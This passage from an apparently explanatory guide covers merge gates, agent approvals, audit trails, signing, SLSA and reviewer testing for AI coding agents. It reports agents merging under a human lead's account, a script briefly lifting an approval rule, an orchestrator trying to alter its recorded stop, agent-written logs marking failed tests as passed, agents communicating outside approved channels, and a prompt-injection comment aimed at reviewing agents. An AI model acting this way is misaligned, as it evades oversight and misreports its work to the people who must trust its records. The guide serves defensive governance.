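A code-owners file lists which accounts are responsible for which files, and GitHub can require one of them to approve any change to those files. If the shop's file names only Marta and Owen, the shop-reviewer account can still comment and submit a verdict, but its approval doesn't satisfy the rule. This is useful because GitHub uses the same permission for opening and reviewing pull requests, so the shop can't withhold only the ability to approve. The code-owners file itself also needs a human owner, so that an agent can't add its own account without a human's approval.

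The rule compares accounts, as every GitHub rule does. If the lead's account had been on the list at Bashi AI, the rule would have stopped none of the 71 merges, because the agents were using that account. Manji therefore recommends combining the rule with separate identities for agents and keeping approval credentials away from them. He cites another project that moved its agent to a separate GitHub App in October 2026 after finding the same problem.

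The last-push rule requires approval from someone other than whoever pushed last. Without it, if shop-implementer opens a pull request and Owen adds a commit, Owen could approve the whole change, including his own lines, because he isn't the pull request's author. It's unclear whether the rule would have affected the 71 merges. The lead's account made the last push on some of them, but only to bring the branch up to date, and Manji hasn't tested whether GitHub counts that.

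A merge queue tests each change together with the latest main and the changes ahead of it, and merges the change only if the combination passes. With a suitable test, the queue would catch two changes that each pass alone but are incompatible because one treats a discount as a percentage and the other as an amount in pence.

The queue would also spare Owen some repeated approvals. GitHub dismissed 106 approvals at Bashi AI, 29 of them because a commit merged main into the branch to update it. One engineer described approving again after such an update as "close to zero effort". People who do this several times a day may stop looking at what changed.

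Protecting intermediate branches makes merging slower. If the same rules had applied to the stack of eight, each merge would have given the next pull request a new revision that needed its own approval and test run. With a ten-minute test run, the six affected merges would have taken at least an hour instead of one minute. For a small shop, it's simpler to let agents combine working branches freely and have a person review the combined change before it enters main. This works only if the combined change is small enough to read, so Marta should limit the length of a stack.

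Only Marta and Owen should be able to change these settings. The four agent roles already lack that permission, and the program that issues their tokens shouldn't have it either.

### The shop's gate in practice

Marta could still approve the work she requested, because shop-implementer opened the pull request. According to Manji, GitHub doesn't count the requester's approval when its own coding agent does the work. The shop can apply a similar rule by adding a required check that looks up on the board who approved the ticket and passes only if a different person has approved the pull request.

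Here is how the complete gate would treat several attempts to merge 9b7d.

| What happens | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The tests pass and only shop-reviewer approves | Blocked | It is not a code owner |
| Owen approves 4c1e, then impl-3 pushes 9b7d | Blocked | GitHub dismisses the old approval |
| Owen pushes 9b7d himself and approves it | Blocked | He made the last push |
| Only Marta approves | Blocked | She requested the change |
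| Owen approves, adding "once the emails are fixed" | Merged | GitHub ignores the condition |
| An agent approves with Owen's login | Merged | GitHub sees only Owen's account |

The third row can leave a two-person team unable to merge. Owen can't approve because he pushed the last commit, and Marta's approval isn't enough because she requested the work. To avoid this, Owen should describe the repair and let the implementer make it, as the reviewing agents do.

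The incident in the fifth row happened at Bashi AI. On 16 October an engineer approved two pull requests on the condition that somebody first fix a figure that would otherwise pass as valid. GitHub recorded ordinary approvals, and the lead's account merged both without the fix. A reviewer who has a condition should request changes and approve only once it is met.

No setting prevents the case in the last row, so Owen has to keep his login out of every agent's reach, for instance by approving from a device that runs no agents. His approval is then evidence that he made the decision, because agents can't use the channel it came through. An agent's note that "Owen agreed" is weaker evidence.

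The shop should also write down what an approval means. At Bashi AI it apparently meant the engineer had checked the agents' findings and accepted the change. One engineer usually read "a good part of the diff, but not every line". That may be a reasonable standard, but an auditor could wrongly assume that Owen reads every line.

### Whether an agent's approval should count

The gate above doesn't count approvals from agents, and not everyone agrees with that. Manji reports that on 1 September 2026 GitHub began letting Copilot's review agent submit approvals that count towards the required number. He contrasts this with Anthropic's review agents, which in March 2026 commented on nearly every internal pull request but didn't approve any.

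Anthropic's practice seems to have changed since, at least for Claude Code. In July, Willison (2026) asked whether a person reviews every line of it, in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*. Cat Wu answered that a code owner always manually reviews critical changes to the core, but that Claude increasingly does the whole review for changes to the outer layers.

The team took more than six months to reach this point. At first, people reviewed everything. They stopped reviewing particular files once the automated review was, in Wu's words, "catching 100% of the issues there". When a pull request causes an incident, the team adds it to a set of test cases that later versions of the reviewer have to catch.

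A reviewer that has caught all of n known defects could still have a true miss rate as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. That is 10% for 30 defects and 1% for 300. The calculation leaves out defects that nobody noticed. Even so, removing human review from one group of files at a time, and recording what goes wrong, is a much better test than removing it everywhere at once.

Vercel, which hosts websites, lets an agent review and merge pull requests without a human reviewer in one repository that gets over 400 a week. According to Vercel's *58 percent of prs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, the agent now handles 58 percent of them, and the average time to merge fell from 29 hours to 10.9. A gate that approved everything would be faster still, so these figures have to be read alongside the number of defects that reached users.

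*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) makes the broadest argument for counting agents' approvals. Monperrus argues that agents can now serve every purpose of review, including finding defects, enforcing standards and spreading knowledge, at lower cost than people. He considers it a dead end to have agents write code that people must review, for two reasons. People can't find subtle errors in hundreds of plausible lines, so they approve whatever looks right and passes the tests. And as agents write more code, the queue for human review grows and each review becomes more hurried.

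He would replace the human approval with a structured sign-off from an independent agent that includes test coverage, security scans and the agent's reasons. People would still approve high-risk changes, new architecture, and regulated code for which a named person is legally accountable. An agent reviewer would need its own cryptographically signed identity, so the proposal doesn't support letting agents approve in a person's name.

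The second half of this argument is stronger than the first. Bashi AI's records fit Monperrus's description of approvals that satisfy a rule without showing that anyone examined the code. He also cites research at Microsoft which found that human reviewers rarely catch deep logical bugs. But he offers no new experiment, and much of his evidence that agents are capable comes from SWE-bench, which measures how well they fix reported issues, not how well they find unreported faults in someone else's change. He also calls agent reviews deterministic, but in Song's experiments the same model found different errors when it reviewed the same work repeatedly.

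Monperrus acknowledges that an agent may miss a defect and silently approve, so he would run several agents and require all of them to agree. That would help against mistakes the agents make independently, but much less against mistakes they share. It could also block almost every merge, since the average Opus review in Song's experiment contained about three findings that matched no planted error. To avoid this, the rule would have to count only serious findings as disagreement, but severity labels separated real errors from false alarms poorly.

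Another objection is prompt injection, in which someone puts instructions to the reviewing model inside the change itself. For example, they could add a comment to discounts.py saying that the security team has already approved the file. Monperrus concedes that no defence fully solves this, and that human reviewers don't have the same weakness. He also addresses the objection that a person must be accountable, replying that ethical questions belong in the requirements and in monitoring after release, with people handling whatever the agents flag as risky. This leaves open who is accountable for a harmful change that no agent flagged.

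The experience of the two engineers at Bashi AI doesn't fully support either side. They told Manji that review mattered when they tested a change against something outside it, such as real data or boundary values, and added little when they only read the changed lines. One found a test that failed in three of five local runs although continuous integration had passed. An agent could also rerun a test five times, but someone has to think of doing so, and a person who only validates an agent's findings may never check anything the agent didn't.

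The shop can treat the reviewing agent's verdict as something between a comment and an approval by making it a required check. An open blocking finding then stops the merge, but a clean verdict isn't enough to allow it, so the agent can't get a bad change merged just by missing a problem.

| The reviewing agent | If it misses a defect or obeys an injected instruction | If it raises a false alarm |
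|---|---|---|
| Comments only | Owen may still catch the defect | Owen can ignore it |
| Must pass, with Owen's approval | Owen may still catch the defect | The merge waits until a person clears it |
| Can approve alone | The defect enters main | Owen can approve instead |

The middle row suits prices and payments. If Owen's queue becomes the bottleneck, the shop could let the agent approve changes alone for files where a mistake does little harm, such as help pages, and add other files as the record grows. This would also fit the views of the developers surveyed by Ververs and colleagues. Most wanted a person to decide what is ready to ship, but they were divided over who should review. CC8.1 doesn't require two people, so it doesn't automatically rule out such a policy, but no auditor has yet assessed even Bashi AI's evidence. Manji proposes telling the auditor openly that agents submit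 approvals, and keeping a record that an authorised person was responsible for each decision.

### Testing after the merge

Everything so far assumes that tests finish before a change enters main, which is no longer the case in Anthropic's main repository. *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (13 October 2026) reports that the company's daily merges grew more than tenfold. They averaged about 2,500 in May and had passed 30,000 by September, according to *Anthropic remplace Git par son système interne Scion*, which includes a French translation of the post's opening. A team of seven replaced Git with an in-house system, Scion, in five months.

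At that rate, a merge queue no longer works in its usual form, because hundreds or even thousands of changes could merge while one set of tests was running. A queue has to lock the repository so that changes enter in order, and the Japanese trade publication @IT reports that Anthropic found such a global lock unworkable. Anthropic focused instead on automated tests that run after the merge and before the code is deployed to users. Claude quickly fixes the resulting conflicts.

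The arithmetic shows why. With a ten-minute test run, a queue that tests one change at a time can merge 144 a day. Marta's ten tickets would take 100 minutes, which is tolerable. At 30,000 a day, about 208 changes arrive during each run, so a single queue would have to test them in batches of that size. If a share f of the changes is faulty, a batch of b changes passes with probability

(1 − f)ᵇ

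If each change has a 1% chance of failing (f = 1%), a batch of 10 passes 90% of the time and a batch of 208 only 12%. When a batch fails, the queue has to find the faulty changes while more changes keep arriving. Running several batches in parallel helps, but the later batches have to restart whenever an earlier one fails.

Steve Yegge, the developer of Gas Town, met the same limit at a much smaller scale. About forty agents work on his online game and produce about 175 commits a day, and each build takes half an hour. According to Danjou's *Steve Yegge Deleted the Wrong Thing*, Yegge first tested commits in batches of ten. When a batch failed, he split it to find the fault. The queue still grew to 166. At 48 builds a day, he could have tested 480 commits if every batch had passed, so failed batches had probably used up much of the capacity. He now puts 120 to 150 commits on main at once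 and sends agents to repair whatever breaks.

Danjou, who discloses that he sells merge queues, accepts that testing one change at a time can't keep up but argues that Yegge was wrong to give up the gate before the merge. Before the merge, each failing change still belongs to an agent whose context includes the change's purpose. Afterwards those agents have finished, and others must work out from a broken main what 150 changes were meant to achieve. Danjou would keep the gate and have the queue sort out failures as quickly as possible, though he admits that nobody has built such a queue.

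His objection is weaker where each commit links to a task and a handoff, because the next agent can read the goal and the rejected options there. The harm done by a broken main also matters. In *Merge Queues Were Built for Humans. Agents Don't Wait*, Danjou adds that main is the one point where a team can still coordinate its changes. If Marta's implementers all start from a main that miscalculates discounts, each may build on the error or waste time repairing it.

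Anthropic's move affects when the tests run, not who approves changes. The newsletter Second Thoughts quotes the post as saying that Scion's engineers still review every change to that system, though they now check each change's intent instead of reading every line. They often had to tell Claude "no", for example when it violated a core constraint of the system. Anthropic calls its workload unusual and doesn't present Scion as a general replacement for Git.

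If a team moves its tests to after the merge, the core gate property applies to each deployment. The team then needs evidence that, before users received the release, every change in it had a valid approval and the required check passed on the exact revision released. Manji makes the same point about naming the boundary that a gate protects. In the shop, changes merged to main go straight to customers, so a test after the merge would come too late unless Marta first added a separate release step. She has little reason to add one for ten changes a day.

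## Keeping an audit trail that can be checked

Next spring an auditor may ask Marta who changed the discount code, who approved the change, and whether the merge gate was on at the time. GitHub, the work board, the program that issues tokens and the test service each hold part of the answer. Marta has to decide in advance what they record, which program writes each record, and how long the shop keeps it.

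### Eight events and the fields they share

Each record should answer the same basic questions. Here is the one for impl-3's push of the missing winter test.

| Field | Value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 118 | A gap in the numbers reveals a missing record |
| Time | 15 June 2026, 10:05:12 | Puts events from different services in order |
| Event | Commit | Says what happened |
| Agent identity | shop-implementer | Names the account that acted |
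| Session | impl-3 | Separates the five implementers |
| Acting for | Marta | Names the person whose authority the agent used |
| Task | shop-212 | Links the event to the ticket |
| Revision | 9b7d | Ties the event to exact code |
| Result | Accepted | Distinguishes an attempt from a completed action |
| Cause | Record 115, the request for a winter test | Explains why the agent acted |

Some fields stay empty. For example, Owen has no agent session, and the integrator acts for the whole shop. Each kind of event also needs a few details of its own.

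| Event | Program that should write the record | Extra details |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The board | Fencing number, lease expiry |
| Handoff | The board | The text, and who receives the task |
| Tool call | The program that runs the agent | Command, exit code, hash of the output |
| Commit | GitHub, when the push arrives | Branch, previous revision |
| Review | GitHub | Verdict, findings, model and prompt version |
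| Approval | GitHub | Who decided, if someone else submitted it |
| Merge | GitHub | Destination branch, new commit on main, test run relied on |
| Change of permissions | GitHub or the token-issuing program | Old and new setting, reason |

Programs, rather than agents, write all of these records. An agent supplies the text of its handoff or review, and the program that receives it adds the time and the session.

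Teams easily forget the last row. Manji could read GitHub's current protection settings but not its past ones, because his company's plan didn't include access to the organisation's audit log. He had to reconstruct the history from a change log and from commands in the agents' transcripts. Those sources would miss any setting that someone changed on the website.

### Joining the records of one change

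An auditor usually starts from software that customers have received and works backwards. For ticket 212, the path is short:

1. The merge record from 10:21 names revision 9b7d and the integrator.
2. Owen's approval from 10:18 names the same revision.
3. The required test passed on 9b7d at 10:14, before the merge.
4. GitHub shows that shop-implementer pushed 9b7d to the branch 212-claim-2.
5. The board shows that impl-3 made the second claim on ticket 212, and the issuing program's log shows that impl-3 held a token at the time.
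6. The board also shows that Marta approved the ticket at 09:02.

If a record is missing, the auditor can still draw some conclusions from the others.

| Missing record | What the other records still show | What the auditor can't conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Marta's approval of the ticket | impl-3 did the work | Anyone with authority asked for it |
| The claim and the token log | An implementer pushed 9b7d | Which session it was |
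| The test run | Owen approved 9b7d | The tests passed before the merge |
| The reviewing agent's verdict | Owen approved 9b7d | Owen had seen the agent's findings |
| Owen's approval | The integrator merged 9b7d | The merge met the rule |
| Changes of permissions | The gate is on today | The gate was on at 10:21 |

A missing approval could mean that Owen never approved or that the shop lost the record. Numbering the records consecutively helps to show which happened. If GitHub's events appear in the log as records 120, 121 and 123, record 122 is missing. If they appear as 120, 121 and 122 with no approval among them, Owen probably didn't approve, provided the program that assigns the numbers receives every event.

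Matching records afterwards is laborious without shared identifiers. Manji matched each merge or approval on GitHub to a command in a transcript by time, allowing ten minutes for direct commands and four hours for scripts that waited for tests. For 262 of 317 merges through the lead's account, he found a session that had issued the command or run a merge script. In another 24, a session had told GitHub to merge automatically once the checks passed, and 24 more came from one-off scripts. He found no command for the other seven. He checked 15 of the merge matches by hand and found one error, a merge linked to a command that somebody had stopped. With a session identifier on each record, the shop could look up the match instead.

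The transcripts still left one gap, because they didn't show who had decided on each approval or merge.

### Recording the decision separately from the proposal

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose filling that gap with a "consensus layer", a shared, versioned record of a project's commitments. Consensus here means the state that authorised people have accepted, and agents don't vote on it. The design has five kinds of record.

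| Record | Contents | Example for ticket 212 |
|---|---|---|
| Intent map | The request, its possible meanings and the chosen one | Marta chose midnight in London over midnight on the server |
| Commitment (called a "claim" in the paper) | A lasting promise, linked to the code that keeps it | Discount codes end at midnight London time |
| Evidence | A check, its result and the version it examined | Summer and winter tests passed on 9b7d |
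| Proposal | The change, its starting version and anything unresolved | Merge 9b7d; the discount emails remain unchecked |
| Decision | Who decided, under which rule and why | Owen accepted the change under the shop's merge rule |

An agent may write the whole proposal, but the project's accepted state changes only when an authorised person adds a decision. Evidence applies to one version, so it can go out of date. If another agent changes the time-zone function in December, the June test stops supporting the promise about midnight until the test service reruns it.

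Wang and colleagues illustrate the need for an audit trail with a request to make slow tools "asynchronous" without breaking existing assistants. One agent makes the tool return a job number, another keeps the old blocking behaviour behind a new kind of function, and a third expects a message when the job finishes. Each change passes its own tests, but the three don't work together, and no record shows which meaning of "asynchronous" a person chose.

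The extra records are meant for changes that affect other code's interfaces, permissions, data migrations or evidence outside the changed lines. Small edits still get the ordinary review. Wang and colleagues accept that a ledger or a well-integrated code platform could hold the same information, so the team doesn't need special software. In the shop, the board could hold the first two kinds of record and GitHub most of the rest.

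There is little evidence so far that the design improves decisions. Ten experienced developers and researchers each reviewed two cases in each of three text formats: loose source fragments, a ledger of linked records, and the same ledger with an index of connections. Together they scored 18 out of 20 with the fragments and 20 out of 20 with each ledger. The two lost points came from one participant who interpreted a label differently but still reached the right decision. Nobody approved a faulty change in any format, so the cases were too easy to show a difference. In a separate questionnaire about the software, all ten agreed that it helped them judge evidence, but none agreed that it reduced mental effort.

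### Who could have written each record

The sample handoff separated an implementer's claims from evidence the implementer couldn't edit, and an auditor needs to make the same distinction for every source. The table lists sources roughly from strongest to weakest, although a signed statement's position depends on who holds the key.

| Source | Who could write or alter it | What it can establish |
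|---|---|---|
| Platform log | The platform writes it, but anyone with a person's login can create entries in that person's name | Which account acted, when and on which revision |
| Signed statement | Whoever holds the private key | The key signed exactly this content |
| Transcript copied to separate storage | The program that runs the agent, before the copy | Which commands the session issued |
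| Transcript on the agent's machine | Anyone who can write to the folder, perhaps including the agent | The same, if nobody has edited it |
| Log the agent writes itself | The agent | What the agent reported |
| Commit trailer | Whoever writes the commit message | What that person or agent chose to state |

Abdo and Brom's orchestrator tried to change its own recorded stop, which shows why an agent's log ranks so low. Manji had a similar problem with his change log, which listed failed tests as passed and was partly written by agents. He used it only for dates and causes, and checked every merge gate result against GitHub's records.

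Even the strongest log covers only the channels that feed it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents involved in an attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, communicated outside any approved channel, according to an August report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. So even if the board looks complete, agents may have exchanged information elsewhere. The shop can reduce this risk by letting each container connect only to the services its task requires and by recording both successful and refused connections.

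### Commit trailers and the Linux kernel's experiment

A commit trailer is a line at the end of a commit message, such as "Co-authored-by" followed by a name. It stays with the code and is free to add, but the person or agent that writes the message can leave it out. At Bashi AI, sessions added trailers inconsistently, so a missing trailer was almost no evidence that a person had done the work. Manji checked 342 pull requests from the lead's account that had no agent marker, and found that an agent session had opened 330 of them.

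Another problem with "Co-authored-by" is that developers already use it to credit people. Attested Delivery's *Recording AI Authorship in Provenance* recommends a separate trailer for agents, partly because a tool can change the credit after a developer last looks at it.

The first version of the Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* asked contributors to add a separate "Assisted-by" trailer naming the tool and model version. Within a year, Brauner (2026) shortened it to "Assisted-by: LLM" in a July patch, arguing that model names gave companies free advertising and maintainers little useful information.

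On 8 October the kernel's maintainers agreed to drop the tag. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) reports that 1,884 of 18,533 changes in one development cycle, or about 10%, carried it. One maintainer guessed that roughly 90% of contributors were using language models. A contributor may use a model for only some changes, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but the tag clearly missed many changes made with a model. Some contributors didn't know the rule, and others feared a backlash if they followed it. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer who had defended the tag, came to support removing it, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules*.

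By early November, the Linux kernel documentation no longer called for "Assisted-by". It still forbids agents to add "Signed-off-by", the line in which a contributor certifies that they have the right to submit the code. The person who adds that line takes full responsibility for the change.

The kernel thus still records the responsible person but no longer records the tool. Marta needs both records, because she can't revoke a faulty agent's access without knowing which agent it was. When the integrator merges a change, it could copy the task and session from the board into a trailer. The trailer would point to stronger records, which a reader could check to detect a false trailer.

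### Formats that mark individual lines

Git's blame command shows which commit last changed a line, but not whether a person or an agent wrote it. Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) is a draft format for recording that information. Each trace record lists the changed files, the line ranges in each file, and the conversation that produced them. It can label a range as human, AI, mixed or unknown, and name the model. To find the origin of a line, a program runs blame to get the commit, then finds the trace record for that commit and the range that contains the line.

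The draft has weaknesses as an audit format:

- The commit identifier is optional, although the lookup depends on it.
- It has no standard fields for the task, the person acted for or an approval.
- It doesn't say where to store the records, and it has no field for a signature.
- Its examples use MurmurHash3 to follow code that moves. This is a fast hash for lookups, and somebody could deliberately construct different text with the same value.

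The schema also requires a two-part version number, such as 1.0, but the draft's own "minimal valid" example uses 0.1.0, so a strict checker would reject the example. Marta can still use the format for line ranges if she makes the commit identifier mandatory and puts the task and session in the field for extra data.

In April, Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026) reported early interest from teams that wanted to trace agents' changes. Existing tools differ in how well they protect the records. *agent-trace CLI* writes its records to a folder in the user's home directory and shares them through Git notes, which are comments attached to a commit. An agent that runs under the same user account could probably edit that folder. *agentdiff* signs each record, which helps only if the agent can't use the signing key. It also permanently stores an excerpt of the prompt in the repository, so a customer's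 address in a prompt could end up in every copy of the code.

A draft by Birkholz and Heldt (2026) combines line ranges with a record of the session, including messages, tool calls and the model's reasoning. An auditor could use it to trace a suspicious line to the commands that produced it. But a more complete session record is likely to contain more private data.

### What a signature proves

To sign a commit, a program computes a signature from the commit's contents and a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If someone later changes the code, the message or the author's name, the check fails.

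The signature shows that somebody used the key, but not who, so nobody can tell from it whether the key was stolen, as Beyond Identity's *Why is code provenance non negotiable in the age of AI* points out. Beyond Identity sells a remedy, but the problem is real. Trail of Bits' *Supply chain attacks are exploiting our assumptions* (2025) describes an August 2025 attack in which malicious versions of the build tool Nx stole SSH keys and access tokens from thousands of developers. The malware used AI coding tools already on their machines to search for things to steal.

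Marta's signing key should therefore not be in an agent's container. An agent could use it to sign commits, which would then look more convincingly hers than unsigned ones do. A key for shop-implementer would at least identify the role. If the integrator squashes the branch when merging, the implementer's signature stays only on the old commit, so the merge record has to name both the old commit and the new one.

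Signatures can also cover statements about code. in-toto, a framework for recording the steps by which people and programs produce software, defines a standard form for them. The test service could sign this one:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Statement type | in-toto statement, version 1 |
| Subject | Git commit 9b7d, with its full hash |
| Predicate type | Test result |
| Predicate | The check named "test" passed at 10:14 |

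The subject identifies what the statement is about, and the predicate contains a claim about it. A checker verifies the signature with the test service's public key, compares the subject's hash with the merged revision's, and then reads the result. If the hashes differ, the statement doesn't apply to the merged code. The signature would still be valid if impl-3 had weakened the tests beforehand, so the file protections around continuous integration matter just as much.

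A 2026 post on software signing is titled *Signing is for the bad days*. On most days a signature only adds a little computation and configuration. It becomes useful when someone replaces a file or breaks into a build server.

### What SLSA asks of a code platform

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a set of security requirements for producing software. Its *Source* requirements define four levels, each adding to the one before.

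| Level | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 | Keep the code in a version-control system with a unique identifier for each revision |
| 2 | Preserve the history of each branch and record when it changed, who changed it and which controls applied |
| 3 | Enforce the organisation's own rules on protected branches continuously |
| 4 | Have two trusted persons agree to every change |

From level 2, SLSA requires the code platform to issue the record, called source provenance, when it updates the branch. A record that Marta's orchestrator assembled a month later from old messages wouldn't qualify. SLSA lets each platform choose the detailed format, so two platforms' records may contain different fields.

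Under Level 3, if a commit enters main while a control is off, the team has to date the control's continuous operation from a later commit. At Bashi AI, the script that lifted the approval requirement for ten seconds and merged one change would have broken that control's continuity. An auditor who saw only the settings before and after would have missed the interruption.

The fourth level is stricter than the shop's merge gate. It requires either a trusted uploader and a different trusted reviewer, or two trusted reviewers, and SLSA defines a trusted person as a human. An agent uploads the change for ticket 212, so Owen's approval alone would not be enough. Marta would also have to review the change, even though she requested it.

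An organisation may exempt a "trusted robot", such as a program that updates dependencies, only if no single party can influence the robot's identity or code. A coding agent fits this definition poorly if one developer can rewrite its prompt, or if it could follow instructions in a customer's bug report. The shop could reasonably aim for level 3 and state openly that one person reviews each agent's change.

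### A hash chain with three records

The agents don't control GitHub's records, but they may control the shop's own event log. A hash chain can reveal later changes to that log. A hash is a short value computed from data, and in a chain each record's hash also depends on the previous record's hash.

Real systems use a function such as SHA-256. A toy version is easier to check by hand. Write each event as a three-digit number. The first digit is the action (1 for a push, 2 for an approval, 3 for a merge), the second is the actor (3 for impl-3, 5 for shop-reviewer, 6 for the integrator, 8 for Owen), and the last is 2 for revision 9b7d. Then compute

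new hash = remainder of (31 × previous hash + record) ÷ 997

with 0 as the first "previous hash".

Suppose the gate was briefly off and the integrator merged 9b7d with only the reviewing agent's approval. Somebody later changes 252 to 282 in the log so that the approval appears to come from Owen.

| Event | Original record | Original hash | Edited record | Recalculated hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
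| impl-3 pushes 9b7d | 132 | 132 | 132 | 132 |
| Approval of 9b7d | 252 | 356 | 282 | 386 |
| Integrator merges 9b7d | 362 | 431 | 362 | 364 |

For the original approval, 31 × 132 + 252 = 4,344, which leaves a remainder of 356. If an intruder changes only the record, the calculation gives 386, which doesn't match the stored hash of 356. If the intruder also changes that hash to 386, the mismatch moves to the merge, whose stored hash is 431 but should now be 364. An intruder who can write to the whole log can replace the merge's hash too, and the edited chain will then look consistent.

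To detect that, the shop needs a copy of the last hash somewhere the intruder can't reach. If Owen's separate storage holds 431 for the third record and the log now ends in 364, somebody has changed the log. The copy also reveals when records have been deleted from the end of the log. Without it, an intruder could delete the merge record and leave a valid chain of two records ending in 356.

Neither the chain nor the copy reveals a record that was false from the start. If an agent uses Owen's login to approve the change, the log records 282 immediately, and the hashes are 386 and 364, as in the edited chain. But Owen's copy is also 364, so everything matches.

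An intruder can rewrite only the records added since the shop last copied the latest hash without being noticed. If the shop copies it every hour, that is at most an hour of records. The toy function would not stop a determined forger, because many different records share each of its 997 possible values. By contrast, nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash.

Git already works much like this. As SLSA notes, each revision's identifier depends on the ones before it, so changing an old commit changes every later identifier. A forced push can still replace the end of a branch, so SLSA requires platforms to block forced pushes on protected branches. Git's chain also doesn't record approvals, claims or permission changes, so those need a separate chain.

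### How long to keep the records

Claude Code deletes session transcripts after about 30 days, according to Manji. His study covered 88 days, but the surviving transcripts began 55 days in. An audit that looks back a year would find almost nothing about individual sessions unless the team had copied the transcripts elsewhere.

Privacy is a better reason than storage cost to delete transcripts, since they can contain passwords, customers' addresses and anything else that a command printed. Storage costs too little to matter. The logs that KC and Budathoki passed between agents came to about 87,000 characters each, and 42 sessions a day at that size produce about 3.7 megabytes, or 1.3 gigabytes a year.

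| Record | Suggested period | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Event records and hashes | 18 months | Covers a year under audit and six months to finish the audit |
| Full transcripts | 90 days | Leaves time to investigate most bugs |
| Transcripts from an incident | Until the investigation closes | People may need the exact commands |

These periods are judgements, not legal minimums. An early draft of SLSA also set 18 months as the retention period for source history at its third level, and indefinite retention at its fourth.

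Deleting part of a hash chain normally breaks it, so the shop can keep each transcript in a separate file and put only its hash in the event log. After the 90 days, a program deletes the file and the chain stays intact. The auditor can still see that the transcript existed and when the session ended, but not what it contained. If a deleted text was short, such as an email address, somebody could guess it by hashing likely candidates. The shop can prevent this by adding a long random value to each file before hashing, then deleting the value along with the file.

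The program that writes the log should also remove known passwords and tokens before it saves anything. If one still ends up in the log, Marta should replace it before deleting the record, because deleting the record doesn't remove copies that other people or programs have already made.

Private data in Git is harder to remove. Rewriting the commit gives it and all later commits new identifiers, so old approvals and test results no longer match them. SLSA allows such removals only for legal or privacy reasons. It recommends that an administrator and a second trusted person agree to the removal, and that the team log it, privately if necessary. The shop's log should also map the old identifiers to the new ones.

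### Which laws require a log

No law appears to require an ordinary online shop specifically to log what its coding agents do. The EU's AI Act comes closest, because it will require that high-risk AI systems record events automatically and that the organisations providing or using them keep those logs for at least six months. Its list of high-risk uses includes certain systems for hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure, but does not include writing software.

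A team could still come under the Act because of how it uses an agent. The employment category includes systems that allocate work based on people's behaviour or evaluate their performance. If Marta's orchestrator began assigning tickets to Owen based on his past speed, she would need legal advice before assuming it was only a coding tool. A team that builds a high-risk product has logging duties for that product, whether people or agents wrote its code.

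Data protection law applies much more directly, and it limits what the shop may keep. Under the UK GDPR, the shop needs a lawful reason to hold personal data and may not keep it longer than that reason requires. These rules cover customers' details in a transcript and the log's record of Marta's and Owen's work. Both developers can ask for a copy of the data about them. The shop should tell them what it logs, and shouldn't quietly use the audit log to measure their productivity.

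Most teams will keep these records because a client or an auditor asks for them. SOC 2, for example, is voluntary, and its rule on changes doesn't prescribe a particular log.

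## Measuring whether review catches defects and what it costs

The audit trail can show that a reviewing agent examined 9b7d and that Owen approved it, but not whether either of them would have noticed a bug. Marta can find out by testing the reviewers on known defects and tracking what happens to real findings and accepted changes. She can use the same records to calculate what each accepted change costs.

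### Testing the reviewer on known defects

The shop's own past bugs make a good test. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, describe a method that Marta can copy on a small scale:

1. Choose bugs that people found and fixed after the merge. For each one, use Git's blame command to find the earlier pull request that last changed the faulty lines.
2. Restore the repository to the state a reviewer would have seen, and delete all later history so that the agent can't look up the fix.
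3. Run the reviewing agent with its normal prompt, without mentioning a bug.
4. Compare the findings with the known bug. A comment on the right file counts only if it describes that bug.

Blame sometimes points to a pull request that only tidied the line. Yang and colleagues used a language model to remove such cases. They then checked 40 tasks by hand and found that 37 were valid. With 30 bugs, Marta can check them all herself.

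If the shop has too few past bugs, Marta can plant some, for example by making a discount code expire a day late. Planted bugs tend to be simpler than real ones, so the reviewer's score may be too high. Anthropic's security team tests new reviewing agents by trying to insert malicious changes, according to Clinton's *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*. A person has to approve a new agent's comments until it has proved reliable. Marta's test should also include changes with no known bug, because a reviewer that objected to every line would find every planted bug.

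Suppose the reviewer finds 18 of the 30 bugs, or 60%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 75%, so the test can't distinguish a reviewer that catches half of all bugs from one that catches 70%. With 100 bugs and the same catch rate, the interval would still run from 50% to 69%.

She can test Owen in the same way by occasionally putting a planted bug in his normal queue. He should know that this happens, but not when. A required check should block the merge even if he approves it.

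Yang and colleagues ran their test on 1,000 pull requests from 98 open-source repositories. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the merge. In the table, a bug counts as found if it was among the agent's first five findings.

| Model | Bugs that people caught in review | Bugs that people missed in review | Cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | $2.97 |
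| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% | $1.76 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% | $1.77 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 63.9% | 47.8% | $0.62 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.0% | 23.0% | $0.24 |

Most of the researchers work at Microsoft, which sells its own reviewing agent, and they ran all of these models in Microsoft's Copilot program. But not all the results were favourable to such products. On 800 tasks from two private repositories at one large company, performance fell by up to 25.5%. Only 22.8% of the bugs in those tasks were visible in the changed lines alone, compared with 46.1% in the open-source tasks. Marta therefore can't assume that a published score applies to her code.

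### Counting what happens to each finding

A test on known bugs covers only a few changes, so Marta can also record whether each finding in everyday reviews led to a change. *CodeReviewBench* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) did this for about 500,000 public pull requests. A language model extracted each tool's suggestions and checked whether the developers' later commits or comments addressed them. Precision was the share of suggestions that developers acted on, and recall was the share of all the issues they addressed that the tool had raised.

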